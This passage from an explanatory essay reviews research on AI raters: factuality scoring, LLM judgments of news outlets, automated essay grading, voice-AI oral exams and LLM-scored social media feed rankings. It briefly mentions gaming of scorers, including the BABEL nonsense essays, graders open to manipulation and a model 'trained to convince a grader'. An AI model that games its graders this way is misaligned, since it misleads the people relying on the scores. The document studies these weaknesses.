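The result depends on K, though. If K were 2, both replies would have a recall of 1, and the evasive one would again score higher, at 1.00 to 0.89. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims that a group of models makes on the same questions. Amatya and colleagues found that choosing a different group of models could change the F1 score of identical answers by more than 0.1. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects this kind of recall as too crude and reports the number of supported claims instead.

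A better measure of coverage starts with a list of facts that a good answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) extracts this list from documents found by searching for the question. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* avoids the search by scoring explanations of motor-racing strategy, for which it has complete data on every pit stop. Matching an answer to the list can still be difficult, because it may take several of the answer's claims together to cover one fact. *LongRecall* (2025) points out that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of claims, and ten claims have over 1,000.

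Someone also has to decide which facts go on the list, and that choice is not factual, though the labels may be. For the street, the list might include where the buses would go, when lorries could deliver and how ambulances would get through. A resident who uses a wheelchair would add the distance from the new bus stop to the pharmacy.

### How accurate these scores are

Two researchers on Amatya's team checked 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's labels. VeriScore's labels matched their joint verdict on 84% of the claims, and the two researchers agreed with each other on 78%. VeriScore was less reliable when it rejected a claim than when it accepted one. Where the two researchers agreed, it was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

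This can make an answer look much worse than it is. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote short biographies, VeriScore accepted an average of 12.0 of the 27.6 claims in each. If people accepted 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted and 35% of those it rejected, as in the human check, they would accept about 17 claims per biography (12.0 × 0.97 + 15.6 × 0.35). This estimate is rough because the percentages come from claims clear enough for two people to agree on, but it suggests that the council should spend most of its checking time on rejected claims.

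Many wrong rejections probably come from missing evidence, because VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one if the search finds no support. Scores also depend on which evidence is used. When Amatya and colleagues checked each biography against its subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about twenty points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed.

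Missing evidence would be a serious problem in the consultation, because no web page could confirm the furious resident's near miss at the crossing. If there were only two labels, her story would count against her just as an invented one would. The council should at least report unverifiable claims separately, and it could decide not to score first-hand accounts at all.

Irrelevant facts cause the opposite error. Suppose the chatbot adds ten true sentences about the history of the bus company to its full reply. Its precision rises to 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90 and its recall to 1, so its F1 score rises from 0.80 to 0.95. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in roughly two fifths of the long answers they tested. When they used another AI rater to remove these claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points. That probably overestimates the problem, since people agreed with only 55% of the removals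 they checked.

Splitting the text into claims isn't very repeatable either. When VeriScore scored the same answers twice, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

Political claims are harder still. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on over 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Standard models that relied on memory had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3, averaged over the six labels. Random guessing would score about 0.17 if the labels were equally common. Reasoning before answering hardly helped, and web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's own verdicts were online.

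The scale is part of the difficulty, because telling "Mostly True" from its neighbours is a matter of judgment. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 was right nearly 70% of the time when it only had to choose between true and false. Their own tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

### True claims that mislead

Checking claims separately can't catch the comment about the bakery, which gets full marks because each sentence is true. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) makes the general criticism that a flat list of yes-or-no checks can't represent how facts are ordered and grouped, or what an answer leaves out.

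Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested how much this matters in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events and shuffled the events within each summary. A language model then wrote a smooth new summary with the events in the wrong order. In one original summary, a man's violence leads a woman to leave him and go out with someone else. In the shuffled version, she goes out with someone else first, so his violence looks like a response.

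The researchers measured how often a rater scored a correct summary above a misleading one. FActScore, an earlier claim-by-claim system, did so 50% of the time, the same as guessing. GPT-4o mini, reading the whole summary at once, did best with 64%. The raters were small or older models, so these results are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do when they read the whole text. A claim-by-claim method will fail with any model because it discards the order of the claims before the model reads them.

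Zheng and colleagues got better results by also checking the order of events. That works for their summaries, which contain a false claim about what happened first. The bakery comment gives events in the right order but misleads by leaving out the January announcement. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies a deliberate version of this, in which coordinated accounts post true fragments that suggest an unsupported conclusion.

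The council could handle some of these cases by asking several people what they concluded from a comment. If most say that the car-free weekend put the bakery out of business, the council can put that conclusion through the same four steps as any other claim. An AI rater could suggest conclusions that readers might draw, but the council would still have to ask readers whether they drew them.

### Rating a source without checking its claims

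Checking every claim is slow, so people often judge the source instead. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this for news. They gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable". They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose reviewers assess outlets against published criteria such as accuracy and transparency.

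The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones, and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected 35% of them. Some of these errors are understandable, because a homepage may not show who owns an outlet or how it corrects mistakes.

Nearly half of the outlets in the study were unreliable, which makes the results look better than they would in ordinary use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outlets are unreliable, and a model rejects 95 of them along with 35% of the 900 reliable ones. Of the 410 outlets it rejects, only 95, or 23%, are unreliable.

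Models also wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable outlets of the centre or left. Loru and colleagues suspect that the training data often pairs right-wing vocabulary with misinformation, so models confuse the two. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) found that models' ratings of American outlets were closest to the perceptions of people on the centre-left, while results for German outlets were more mixed.

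One test gave the models only each outlet's web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score fell from 0.86 with the homepage to 0.78 without it, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. So most of their accuracy doesn't depend on reading the homepage. The models may have learned the outlets' reputations, or even the ratings themselves, from their training data.

Loru and colleagues then compared the criteria people and models chose for judging a news outlet. Fifty Italian speakers without training in fact-checking chose and ranked five of six criteria, then browsed and rated six Italian news sites. Agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured transparency about ownership, which people rarely chose, while people gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

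The researchers call the danger "epistemia", the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. The web-address test is good evidence for this worry. The comparison with people isn't good evidence, because the participants' ratings bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's and the agents favoured a criterion that professional fact-checkers use. The comparison also doesn't show how a model reaches its verdict, because the agents picked their criteria before they read anything.

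A written list of criteria may also help more than it did here. *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News* (Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model could help settle disagreements among human experts, especially about cases of "negative targeting".

### Why plausible claims pass, and what search changes

A rater without evidence can only judge a claim by how well it fits what the rater has learned. This often works, because most true claims resemble other true claims. It fails when the truth is surprising or a false version is just as plausible. For example, careful reading won't show whether "the last bus leaves at seven" or "the last bus leaves at eleven" is right. These failures matter more when the text comes from someone who wants to seem right, or from a model trained to convince a grader.

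Style can give a misleading impression of accuracy even in tests of truthfulness. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) rewrites test questions so that a model can't pick the true answer by its length, hedging or use of "not". In one rewritten pair, the true answer is a flat statement that cracking knuckles makes harmless gas bubbles, and the false one is longer and more cautious.

An article in Scientific American argues that the problem is fundamental, because a language model can't form beliefs or check its output against the world. That is a fair description of a model working from memory, but a model that looks up a bus timetable is checking a claim against something outside itself, whether or not it has beliefs.

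Evidence only helps if the rater gets the right facts and is asked the right question. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), AI verifiers judged false answers based on reports that left out important facts. With only the reports, they accepted 96% of the answers as supported and 98% as correct. Given the missing facts, they still accepted 61% when asked whether the answer was supported, but none when asked whether it was correct. The 46 cases were selected, so the exact figures won't carry over to other cases.

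A rater that uses search also has to decide which sources to trust, for example when one page gives a figure of seven and another gives eleven. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studies how language models make this choice when the conflicting facts are equally plausible. It distinguishes between credibility that people presume from the type of source, such as a government site, and credibility based on what others report about the source. Either can mislead a rater, particularly if someone has edited a page to look authoritative.

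DeVerna and colleagues got much better results when they chose the evidence themselves. With summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best model's F1 score rose to 0.90. The summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, so the models mostly had to find the right summary and copy its label. This shows that the models can apply an existing fact-check, but it is weaker evidence of how they would handle a claim that nobody has checked.

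The council could do something similar by putting the current timetable, accident records and delivery permits in one public file, and having the rater cite the document behind each label. If the rater labels a resident's claim about the last bus "contradicted", the resident could then open the timetable and see why, or point out that the council had uploaded last year's.

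## Scoring understanding

A resident can copy the time of the last number 9 bus from the timetable without understanding what closing the street would do to the bus service. If she understands, she can explain why the buses would run late, work out what would change if the street closed only at weekends, and say why a detour along Park Road wouldn't help. These abilities are better evidence of understanding than a correct fact, which can come from memory or luck, but they are harder to score because a rater has to follow reasoning that the resident may have expressed badly.

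Most research on scoring understanding comes from education. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) used a physics task about two astronauts on a spacewalk. Their radio fails, and one can't hear the other shouting until they press their helmets together. Students had to explain both the silence and why touching helmets ended it. Someone who has memorised that space is silent can explain only the silence. Explaining the effect of the helmets requires the idea that sound needs matter to travel through, which the helmets provide.

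A student can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. In *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions* (2025), a student correctly said a steel block would move faster than a wooden one, but thought the wooden block's collision did not conserve momentum. The student would have received full marks on a multiple-choice test.

### Measuring agreement between graders

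To test an automatic grader, researchers usually have people grade the same work and calculate quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). This is a version of Cohen's kappa that takes account of the size of each disagreement, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one:

QWK = 1 − (sum of squared gaps between the two graders) ÷ (sum expected by chance)

Suppose a teacher and an AI rater each give 20 explanations of the spacewalk a 0, 1 or 2:

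| | AI gives 0 | AI gives 1 | AI gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher gives 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Teacher gives 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Teacher gives 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

Six explanations have a gap of one point, so the squared gaps add up to 6. If each grader gave the same number of each mark but assigned them at random, the teacher would give a 0 and the AI a 1 in 6 × 10 ÷ 20 = 3 cases on average. Repeating this calculation for every pair of different marks gives a total of 10 one-point gaps and 3 two-point gaps, whose squares add up to 10 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 22. QWK is therefore 1 − 6 ÷ 22, or 0.73.

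Now suppose the AI gives one worthless explanation a 2 instead of a 1, and one excellent explanation a 1 instead of a 2. The share of cases where the two graders give identical marks drops only from 70% to 65%, but QWK falls to 0.55.

QWK can be low even when errors are small. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) reports a QWK of only 0.27 on a fisheries question, although the AI's marks in that subject were off by about 0.12 on average. As with Cohen's kappa, this can happen when nearly all students get similar marks. The best comparison for an AI's QWK is the QWK between two human graders on the same questions.

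### High marks for nonsense

Automatic essay scoring began in the 1960s with Ellis Batten Page. He knew that a computer couldn't judge whether a writer's words were well chosen, so he used the proportion of uncommon words as a proxy. The testing organisation ETS later built e-rater, which similarly measures features such as grammatical errors, length and vocabulary, and weights them to predict human scores.

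In a 2012 demonstration, machine scores for essays matched human scores reasonably well, according to Education Week (2014). A critique published by the Australian teachers' union AEU NT disputes this, pointing out that graders had marked only content, not writing ability, in the four sets of essays where the machines did best.

In 2014, over four weekly meetings, Les Perelman of MIT and three students built a program to show that a meaningless essay could earn high marks if it did well on the proxies. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) explains that the program turns one to three keywords into grammatical nonsense such as "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper*, relaying a story first reported by the Chronicle of Higher Education, says that the commercial system MY Access! gave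 one of these essays 5.4 out of 6. On a practice site for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, the automated scorer e-rater gave 16 of 38 essays the top mark of 6 and the rest at least a 4. Fourteen of those 16 were at least 950 words long.

In ordinary essays, people who write at length and use rare words often argue better, so a program that measures only length and vocabulary can predict human scores. BABEL's essays had the length and vocabulary but no argument. Agreement with human scores on ordinary essays, however many the developer checks, doesn't show that the program's scores are valid for unusual ones.

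ETS researchers replied in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They generated 106,239 BABEL essays and found that e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. They then trained a detector that perfectly separated BABEL essays from real ones in a test. It flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 real essays, and human graders had given none of the flagged essays more than a 2. They also noted that in high-stakes tests, another human grades any essay that e-rater scores much higher than the first human did.

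Perelman objects that no student could take BABEL into an exam anyway, but students can memorise rare words and pad their sentences. It is less clear how much this raises their scores. Cahill and colleagues cite an ETS study in which replacing up to 5% of the words in essays with rarer ones left 80% to 90% of the scores unchanged. Perelman replies that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. In an older ETS study, experts fooled an early e-rater by repeating paragraphs. The detector solves the problem of BABEL, but Cahill and colleagues accept that BABEL is only one way to game the system.

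### How well language models grade

A language model would probably recognise BABEL's sentences as nonsense, but most studies still test language models on ordinary work. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review of research on grading, concludes that task-specific rubrics do the most to raise agreement between AI graders and people, and that no AI grader using a rubric is yet robust to manipulation.

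The best results on ordinary work are impressive. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) tested models on 32,534 answers to mock versions of the exams that British students take at about 16. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer independently. The models received only the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a short instruction.

| Subject | QWK between the best model and an examiner | QWK between the two examiners |
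|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maths | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The researchers work for Medly AI, whose mock exams supplied the answers. The table shows the best model for each subject, which slightly overstates how well the models do, and the English result comes from only eight questions. As with GPT-5 earlier, part of the models' lead may just reflect less noisy marks. Still, this is good evidence that models can apply a clear mark scheme to typical answers.

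Language models don't always agree with human graders. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), a study of university essays, agreement between models and people, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), ranged from −0.04 to 0.02, which is no better than chance.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combines 890 results from studies in which models graded children's short answers to the same ten questions, and offers some reasons why results vary. Models agreed with people less on reading questions, which depend more on interpreting meaning, than on science questions. How closely people agreed on a question didn't predict how well models would do on it, so a school can't assume that a model will grade a question well because teachers find it easy to grade. Many of the models were old, and Hardy warns readers to trust only the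 direction of his estimates. He also found that many other papers using these questions left out either QWK or some of the questions, and he suspects that researchers are hiding bad results.

### Students who write badly, and explanations that only sound good

Scores that agree well on average can still be wrong for particular students. Feser and Tschisgale collected 116 explanations of the spacewalk from 14- and 15-year-olds in Hamburg. An expert rated each explanation's physics and language separately, ignoring spelling. A second expert rated about a third of them and agreed closely with the first on both. The researchers then scored the physics with nine machine-learning systems and two language models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini.

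All eleven systems were more likely to underestimate explanations with weaker language, though the effect was not always statistically significant. Each one-point drop on the five-level language scale multiplied the odds of underestimation by about 1.3 to 3.9, depending on the system. If a system underestimated 10% of explanations at one level and got the rest right, it would underestimate 13% to 30% at the level below.

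The researchers found no similarly consistent tendency to overrate well-written explanations. But if those explanations were usually correct too, many would already have deserved the top score and couldn't have been overrated. In *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025), an AI grader scored explanations of logic problems about as highly as experts did for clarity, but gave them an average of 2.47 out of 4 for breaking the problem into intermediate goals, compared with the experts' 1.66. A language model had written these explanations, so they were probably more fluent than students' work. Together, the studies suggest that an AI grader is unlikely to overrate a confused student who writes clumsily, but might overrate one who submits polished text.

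Evidence on first-language bias is harder to interpret. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) had a model score 12,100 essays from an English test for non-native speakers. Agreement with the official results, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was 0.70. Among essays in the same official band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages. But part of this gap could reflect real differences in quality, because the bands are broad. The middle one covers official scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and German speakers' essays in it may have been closer to the top than Japanese speakers' essays were, since 61% of all German speakers' essays reached the top band, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers'.

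The older e-rater erred differently, according to research that Perelman cites. It gave test-takers from mainland China over half a point more than human graders did on one GRE essay, and scored African Americans lower than human graders did.

### When the student may not have written the text

All of these studies assume that the student wrote the answer. Once a student can have AI write it, even a perfect score for the text may not measure the student's understanding.

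Suppose 40 students in a class of 100 understand a topic and all write good essays, as do 6 of the 60 who don't understand it. The chance that the author of a good essay understands the topic is then 87% (40 ÷ 46). The next year, half of the 54 students who would have written weaker essays submit good ones written by a chatbot. There are now 73 good essays, and the chance falls to 55%, although the graders judge essays as accurately as before. Checking a sample against human grades wouldn't reveal the change, because human graders would also give the chatbot's essays high marks.

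*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes this happening at New York University. Students in a course on managing AI products submitted thoughtful analyses, but many couldn't explain a single decision in them when questioned in class. Detecting AI text is not a dependable solution. The paper cites a study in which untrained readers identified text by GPT-3, a 2020 model, no better than chance, and brief training raised their accuracy only to about 55%.

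*AI-generated Essays* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) found that e-rater also has limitations with essays that AI has written or heavily influenced. According to ETS, this is mainly a problem for unsupervised work, because a supervised test can keep AI out. But a supervised test is a poor way to assess a months-long project.

### Letting an AI ask the questions

An oral exam can test whether a student understands work she has handed in. Fortune (2026) reports that colleges are turning to oral exams for this reason, but examining hundreds of students one by one takes too much time. Ipeirotis and Rizakos therefore had a voice AI conduct the final exam for 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. The AI asked each student about the goals, data and failures of her own project, then about a case from the course, and chose follow-up questions based on her answers. Three language models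 graded the transcript separately, then read one another's reasons and revised their scores. A last step combined the revised scores into a final grade.

The first version had serious faults. It asked several questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns, and interrupted students with "Are you there?" after five seconds of silence. It was supposed to pick cases at random, but chose the same one in six of the first seven exams. For the second group, the researchers had another program pick the cases and added software that rejected turns with more than one question, which cut the rate of such turns to 11%. Interruptions remained a problem even after the researchers raised the silence limit to 15 seconds.

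Grading cost $0.29 per exam for the first group and about $0.96 for the second, plus a $99 monthly voice subscription. At full voice prices, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40, compared with $25 for two human examiners at $25 an hour. Writing a new exam and rubric took four to eight hours.

The accuracy of the grades is less certain. In the first group, the three models gave identical marks on 29% of the rubric's items before they read one another's reasons and on 74% afterwards. The increase is weak evidence of accuracy, because the models were no longer judging independently. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded all 36 exams. The instructor's grades were closest to those of the most lenient model, but the instructor accepted most of the stricter marks after seeing the evidence for them. The stricter models may have noticed real gaps, or they may just have been persuasive.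 Ipeirotis and Rizakos say that only blind regrading by experts could establish validity.

One result suggests that the scores reflected learning. The first group averaged only 1.94 out of 4 on designing experiments, a topic that had received little class time. The instructors taught it more thoroughly the next term, and the average rose to 2.70. However, the students, the examiner's software and one of the grading models had also changed.

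Most students in both groups said the oral exam tested their actual understanding (70% and 66%), but most also found it more stressful than a written exam (83% and 63%). One international student said the difficulty was in "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". Oral exams may therefore repeat the bias Feser and Tschisgale found in written ones, and they also penalise people who need longer to formulate an answer.

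Oral exams don't fully ensure that the answers are the student's own either. These students took the exam at home, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos admit that they couldn't reliably detect a second AI giving someone answers through an earpiece. A university could re-examine a random tenth of its students in person. If those students' scores fell sharply, the university would have reason to distrust the exams taken at home.

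### Comparing scores with later tests

The better test of understanding is what students can do later. Ipeirotis and Rizakos examined each student once, at the end of the course, so their results don't show who still understood the material months later. Fox and colleagues' results don't show this either, because they compared the models' marks with examiners' marks for the same answers.

A school could later test both retention and transfer. Two months after the spacewalk question, students might be told that one astronaut on the Moon hits a rock with a hammer while another rests his helmet against the rock. Under supervision, they would have to say whether the second astronaut hears anything and why. If oral scores predicted these results better than essay scores did, that would be strong evidence for the oral exam. The test could use several new cases with short answers that are easy to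 mark, to avoid rewarding fluency again.

Testing whether oral scores predict delayed test results better than essay scores do would take more students than the New York trial had. If all 73 had taken a delayed test and its results correlated with their oral scores at 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation would run from about 0.31 to 0.65. An essay score with an observed correlation of 0.4 could easily be just as good a predictor.

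## Acting on the scores: experiments with social media feeds

Researchers can also test a score by acting on it and seeing whether the good it is meant to measure improves. Suppose the council moves comments with high thoughtfulness scores to the top of the page for a random half of residents. The ranking guarantees that those residents will read more high-scoring comments, so this alone is not evidence that the scores are useful. But if they also do better than the other residents on a quiz about the street, the scores measure something useful, even if they match human ratings poorly.

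The clearest experiments of this kind so far have used social media feeds, which mainly rank posts by how likely people are to click, like or share them. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) notes that platforms use these signals partly because they are so plentiful. Facebook has also asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Surveys cover too few posts to rank a feed, but an AI rater can score every post.

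### From a codebook to a feed

A "societal objective function", as Jia and colleagues use the term, is a construct from social science turned into a score that a ranking algorithm can raise or lower. They started with eight attitudes from a large study of American partisans led by Voelkel and Willer (2024):

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
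- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- avoidance of contact with the other party's supporters
- rejection of facts that favour the other party.

The original study used survey questions to measure these attitudes in people. A feed needs scores for posts, so Jia and colleagues rated how strongly each post would promote each attitude in its readers, from 1 to 3. For dislike of the other party's supporters, a post started at 1 and gained a point for partisan name-calling and another for emotion or exaggeration. Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts this way and agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.90). GPT-4 used the same codebook, and its total scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the researchers' totals.

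They then tested whether ranking by these scores changes how people feel. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,380 Democrats and Republicans to different versions of a mock feed or to no feed. Those who saw a feed read 60 real posts, which took about seven minutes on average. When the feed used the human ratings to put the most antidemocratic posts at the bottom, readers felt less hostile to the other party than readers of a feed ranked by engagement. The difference was 0.25 standard deviations, which would put about 60% of the first group below the engagement group's median for hostility.

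A later experiment with 558 people used GPT-4's ratings and again found a difference of 0.25. This is a better test of the AI rater than the correlation, because it shows the rater's errors didn't noticeably weaken the effect. With about 200 people in each group, though, the 95% confidence interval in the first experiment ran from about 0.05 to 0.45, so the two effects could still differ a lot. Seven minutes with a mock feed is also very different from ordinary use.

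### The experiment on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, moved the test to people's own feeds on X, without the company's cooperation. The study later appeared in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Participants installed a browser extension, which worked like this:

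1. When someone opened their "For You" feed, the extension intercepted the batch of about 35 posts from X and sent it to the researchers' server.
2. A small language model picked out the political posts.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered eight yes-or-no questions about each political post, one for each attitude. The system flagged any post with at least four yeses.
4. The server changed the order of the posts and returned the feed, which added about three seconds to the first load.

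The participants were American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. In the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, 1,256 of them completed the study. They saw their normal feeds for three days. Over the next seven days, one experiment moved flagged posts down in the feeds of a random half of its 727 participants. A parallel experiment inserted extra flagged posts into the feeds of a random half of its 529 participants, using posts from the feeds of participants with the same political leaning.

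Participants rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), in short surveys within the feed and again the day after the experiment. These ratings were not used to score the posts. The table shows the differences from the control groups, all on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.11 | −2.48 |
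| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Each day-after effect was only just statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the group with fewer flagged posts ran from 0.15 to 4.06. But the two experiments had separate participants, and both effects went in the predicted direction. If the posts made no difference, two results this strong would occur together by chance about once in 3,000 times.

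Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes, which took one week, to about three years of growing hostility between American partisans. The comparison implies that feelings have been cooling by only about 0.7 points a year. A two-point change on a 100-point scale would hardly be noticeable in one person, though it could matter across a whole country if it lasted.

The two effects were about the same size, although one treatment moved down an average of 85 flagged posts per person per day and the other added only 11. The added posts came from the 100 highest-scoring candidates, so each may have had a stronger effect than a typical flagged post. The confidence intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could differ considerably.

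Neither treatment changed how calm or excited people felt in the feed, and the next day's survey found no significant effect on any emotion. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that the changes in anger and sadness were short-lived. However, according to the dataset for *Reranking partisan animosity*, the later survey asked how often people had felt each emotion while reading social media in the past week. That period included the treatment, so the effects wearing off can't fully explain the result. People may not have remembered a small difference, or a five-point scale may have been too coarse to show it.

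### Whether the platform would lose anything

A platform would want to know whether people used X less. The preprint finds no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes, reposts, replies or new posts, and concludes that any effect would be small.

For time spent, that conclusion is too confident. People shown fewer flagged posts spent 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 in their control group. That is a drop of about 10%, which would matter to a company that sells advertising. The drop may well be due to chance, since people shown more flagged posts also spent about 7% less time than their control group. But the experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful loss.

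### What the flagged posts had in common

The experiment shows that moving the flagged posts changed people's feelings, but not that the score measured what it is named for. Piccardi and colleagues cite a test by Jia and colleagues as evidence that the scores match human judgment, but that test used GPT-4 to rate Facebook posts on a three-point scale. Their own experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a faster and less capable model, to answer yes-or-no questions about posts on X. Random mistakes by the model would probably make the effect smaller rather than create one, but systematic mistakes could change what the experiment was testing.

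The questions were broad. The instructions for biased evaluation of facts included posts that "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance", which describes most political argument. Biased evaluation tended to appear with dislike of the other party, avoidance of its supporters and general distrust. Those four attitudes were enough for the system to flag a post as antidemocratic, even if the post did not support violence, cheating or undemocratic candidates.

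The treatment also changed how much politics people saw. Before it began, 32% of the posts they viewed were political, and about a third of those were flagged. Removing 91% of the flagged posts and filling the gaps with a typical mix of other posts would reduce the political share to about 25%. Some of the extra warmth could therefore come from seeing less politics. A third group, with the same number of randomly chosen political posts removed from their feeds, would have separated this effect from the effect of removing flagged posts specifically.

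Choosing posts by their content may work better than choosing them by who wrote them. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports that showing 23,377 users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources had no measurable effect on their feelings towards the other party. But that experiment also reduced the uncivil language users saw, and it took place on a different platform in a different election, so the comparison is only suggestive.

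The researchers also surveyed participants on the other seven attitudes and found no significant changes after correcting for testing several outcomes. So there is good evidence that changing the feed affects warmth between partisans, but not that it affects support for democracy. Voelkel and Willer found that hostility to the other party is linked to willingness to support undemocratic candidates, which is a reason to care about warmth, but reducing the hostility may not reduce that willingness. According to Jia and colleagues, nearly all of the 25 interventions in that study reduced hostility, while only several reduced support for undemocratic practices and violence.

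The dataset has no measure of what people knew about politics. This is a serious omission, because a heated post can also contain news. Someone who sees fewer attacks on the other party may feel warmer towards it but miss a true report of something it did. A platform that ranked by this score should measure what its users know as well as how they feel.

### Letting users choose the values

In the X experiment, researchers decided what to move down. The browser extension built for *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead lets people rank their own X feeds by values they choose from a library of 78. The team started with 145 values from six frameworks, three from psychology and three about social media or recommendation systems. They removed values that a rater couldn't judge from a single post and merged those that usually appeared together.

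This filtering removed "diversity of content", since no single post can be diverse. Someone could therefore ask for more compassion but not for a balanced mix of opinions, even though the mix may matter more for healthy public discussion. Scoring posts one at a time can easily miss qualities of the whole feed.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, wealth and pleasure. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and users set a weight for each value from −1 to 1. The feed then ranks posts by:

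post's total = sum of (user's weight × post's score) over all 19 values

If someone sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 4 − 1 = 3. Another that scores 1 for caring and 6 for wealth gets −2 and ends up much lower.

Both studies compared the model's error with a typical person's. On 4,562 posts, GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, while a person's scores differed from the average of the other people's by 1.07. The *Alexandria* rater's error was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.61 for a person, but this check covered only 12 values with 30 posts each.

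Beating individual people is an easy standard here too. Suppose four people rate a post for caring and give it 0, 0, 0 and 4, perhaps because only the last one noticed that the writer was offering help. Each of the first three is 1.33 points from the average of the others, and the fourth is 4 points away, so the average human error is 2. A model that gives the post a 0 is only 1 point from the human average of 1, so it seems twice as accurate as people even though it failed to detect the offer of help.

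Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also tested whether people could see their values in the results. They showed 141 people pairs of feeds, one in X's order and one ranked by a value the person held strongly. People identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, which means they recognised about half of the feeds if they guessed on the rest. In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed more than one weight identified the value-ranked feed only 61.5% of the time, or about a quarter recognised by the same calculation.

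So the scores affect the feed in ways people can see, but a user who adjusts several values may have trouble telling whether the system is following her instructions. These experiments also don't show that people are better off with the new feeds. Someone may recognise a feed full of caring posts and still feel worse after a month of reading about other people's problems. Testing whether the feeds benefit people would take a randomised trial, as it would with chatbots.

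### Who should choose?

There are good reasons to let users decide, since one rule for everybody will get some cases wrong. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which some people wanted to avoid unreliable posts entirely, while others wanted to see what their relatives were reading so they could discuss it with them. Members of minority groups have reported that platforms mistook their posts about racist abuse for hate speech.

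Some platforms already have tools that give people more choice. Bluesky lets users subscribe to different feed algorithms, and services such as Skyfeed and Graze help people build their own. Mastodon consists of separate servers, each with its own policies. A community could use any of these to offer a feed ranked by a rubric it had written.

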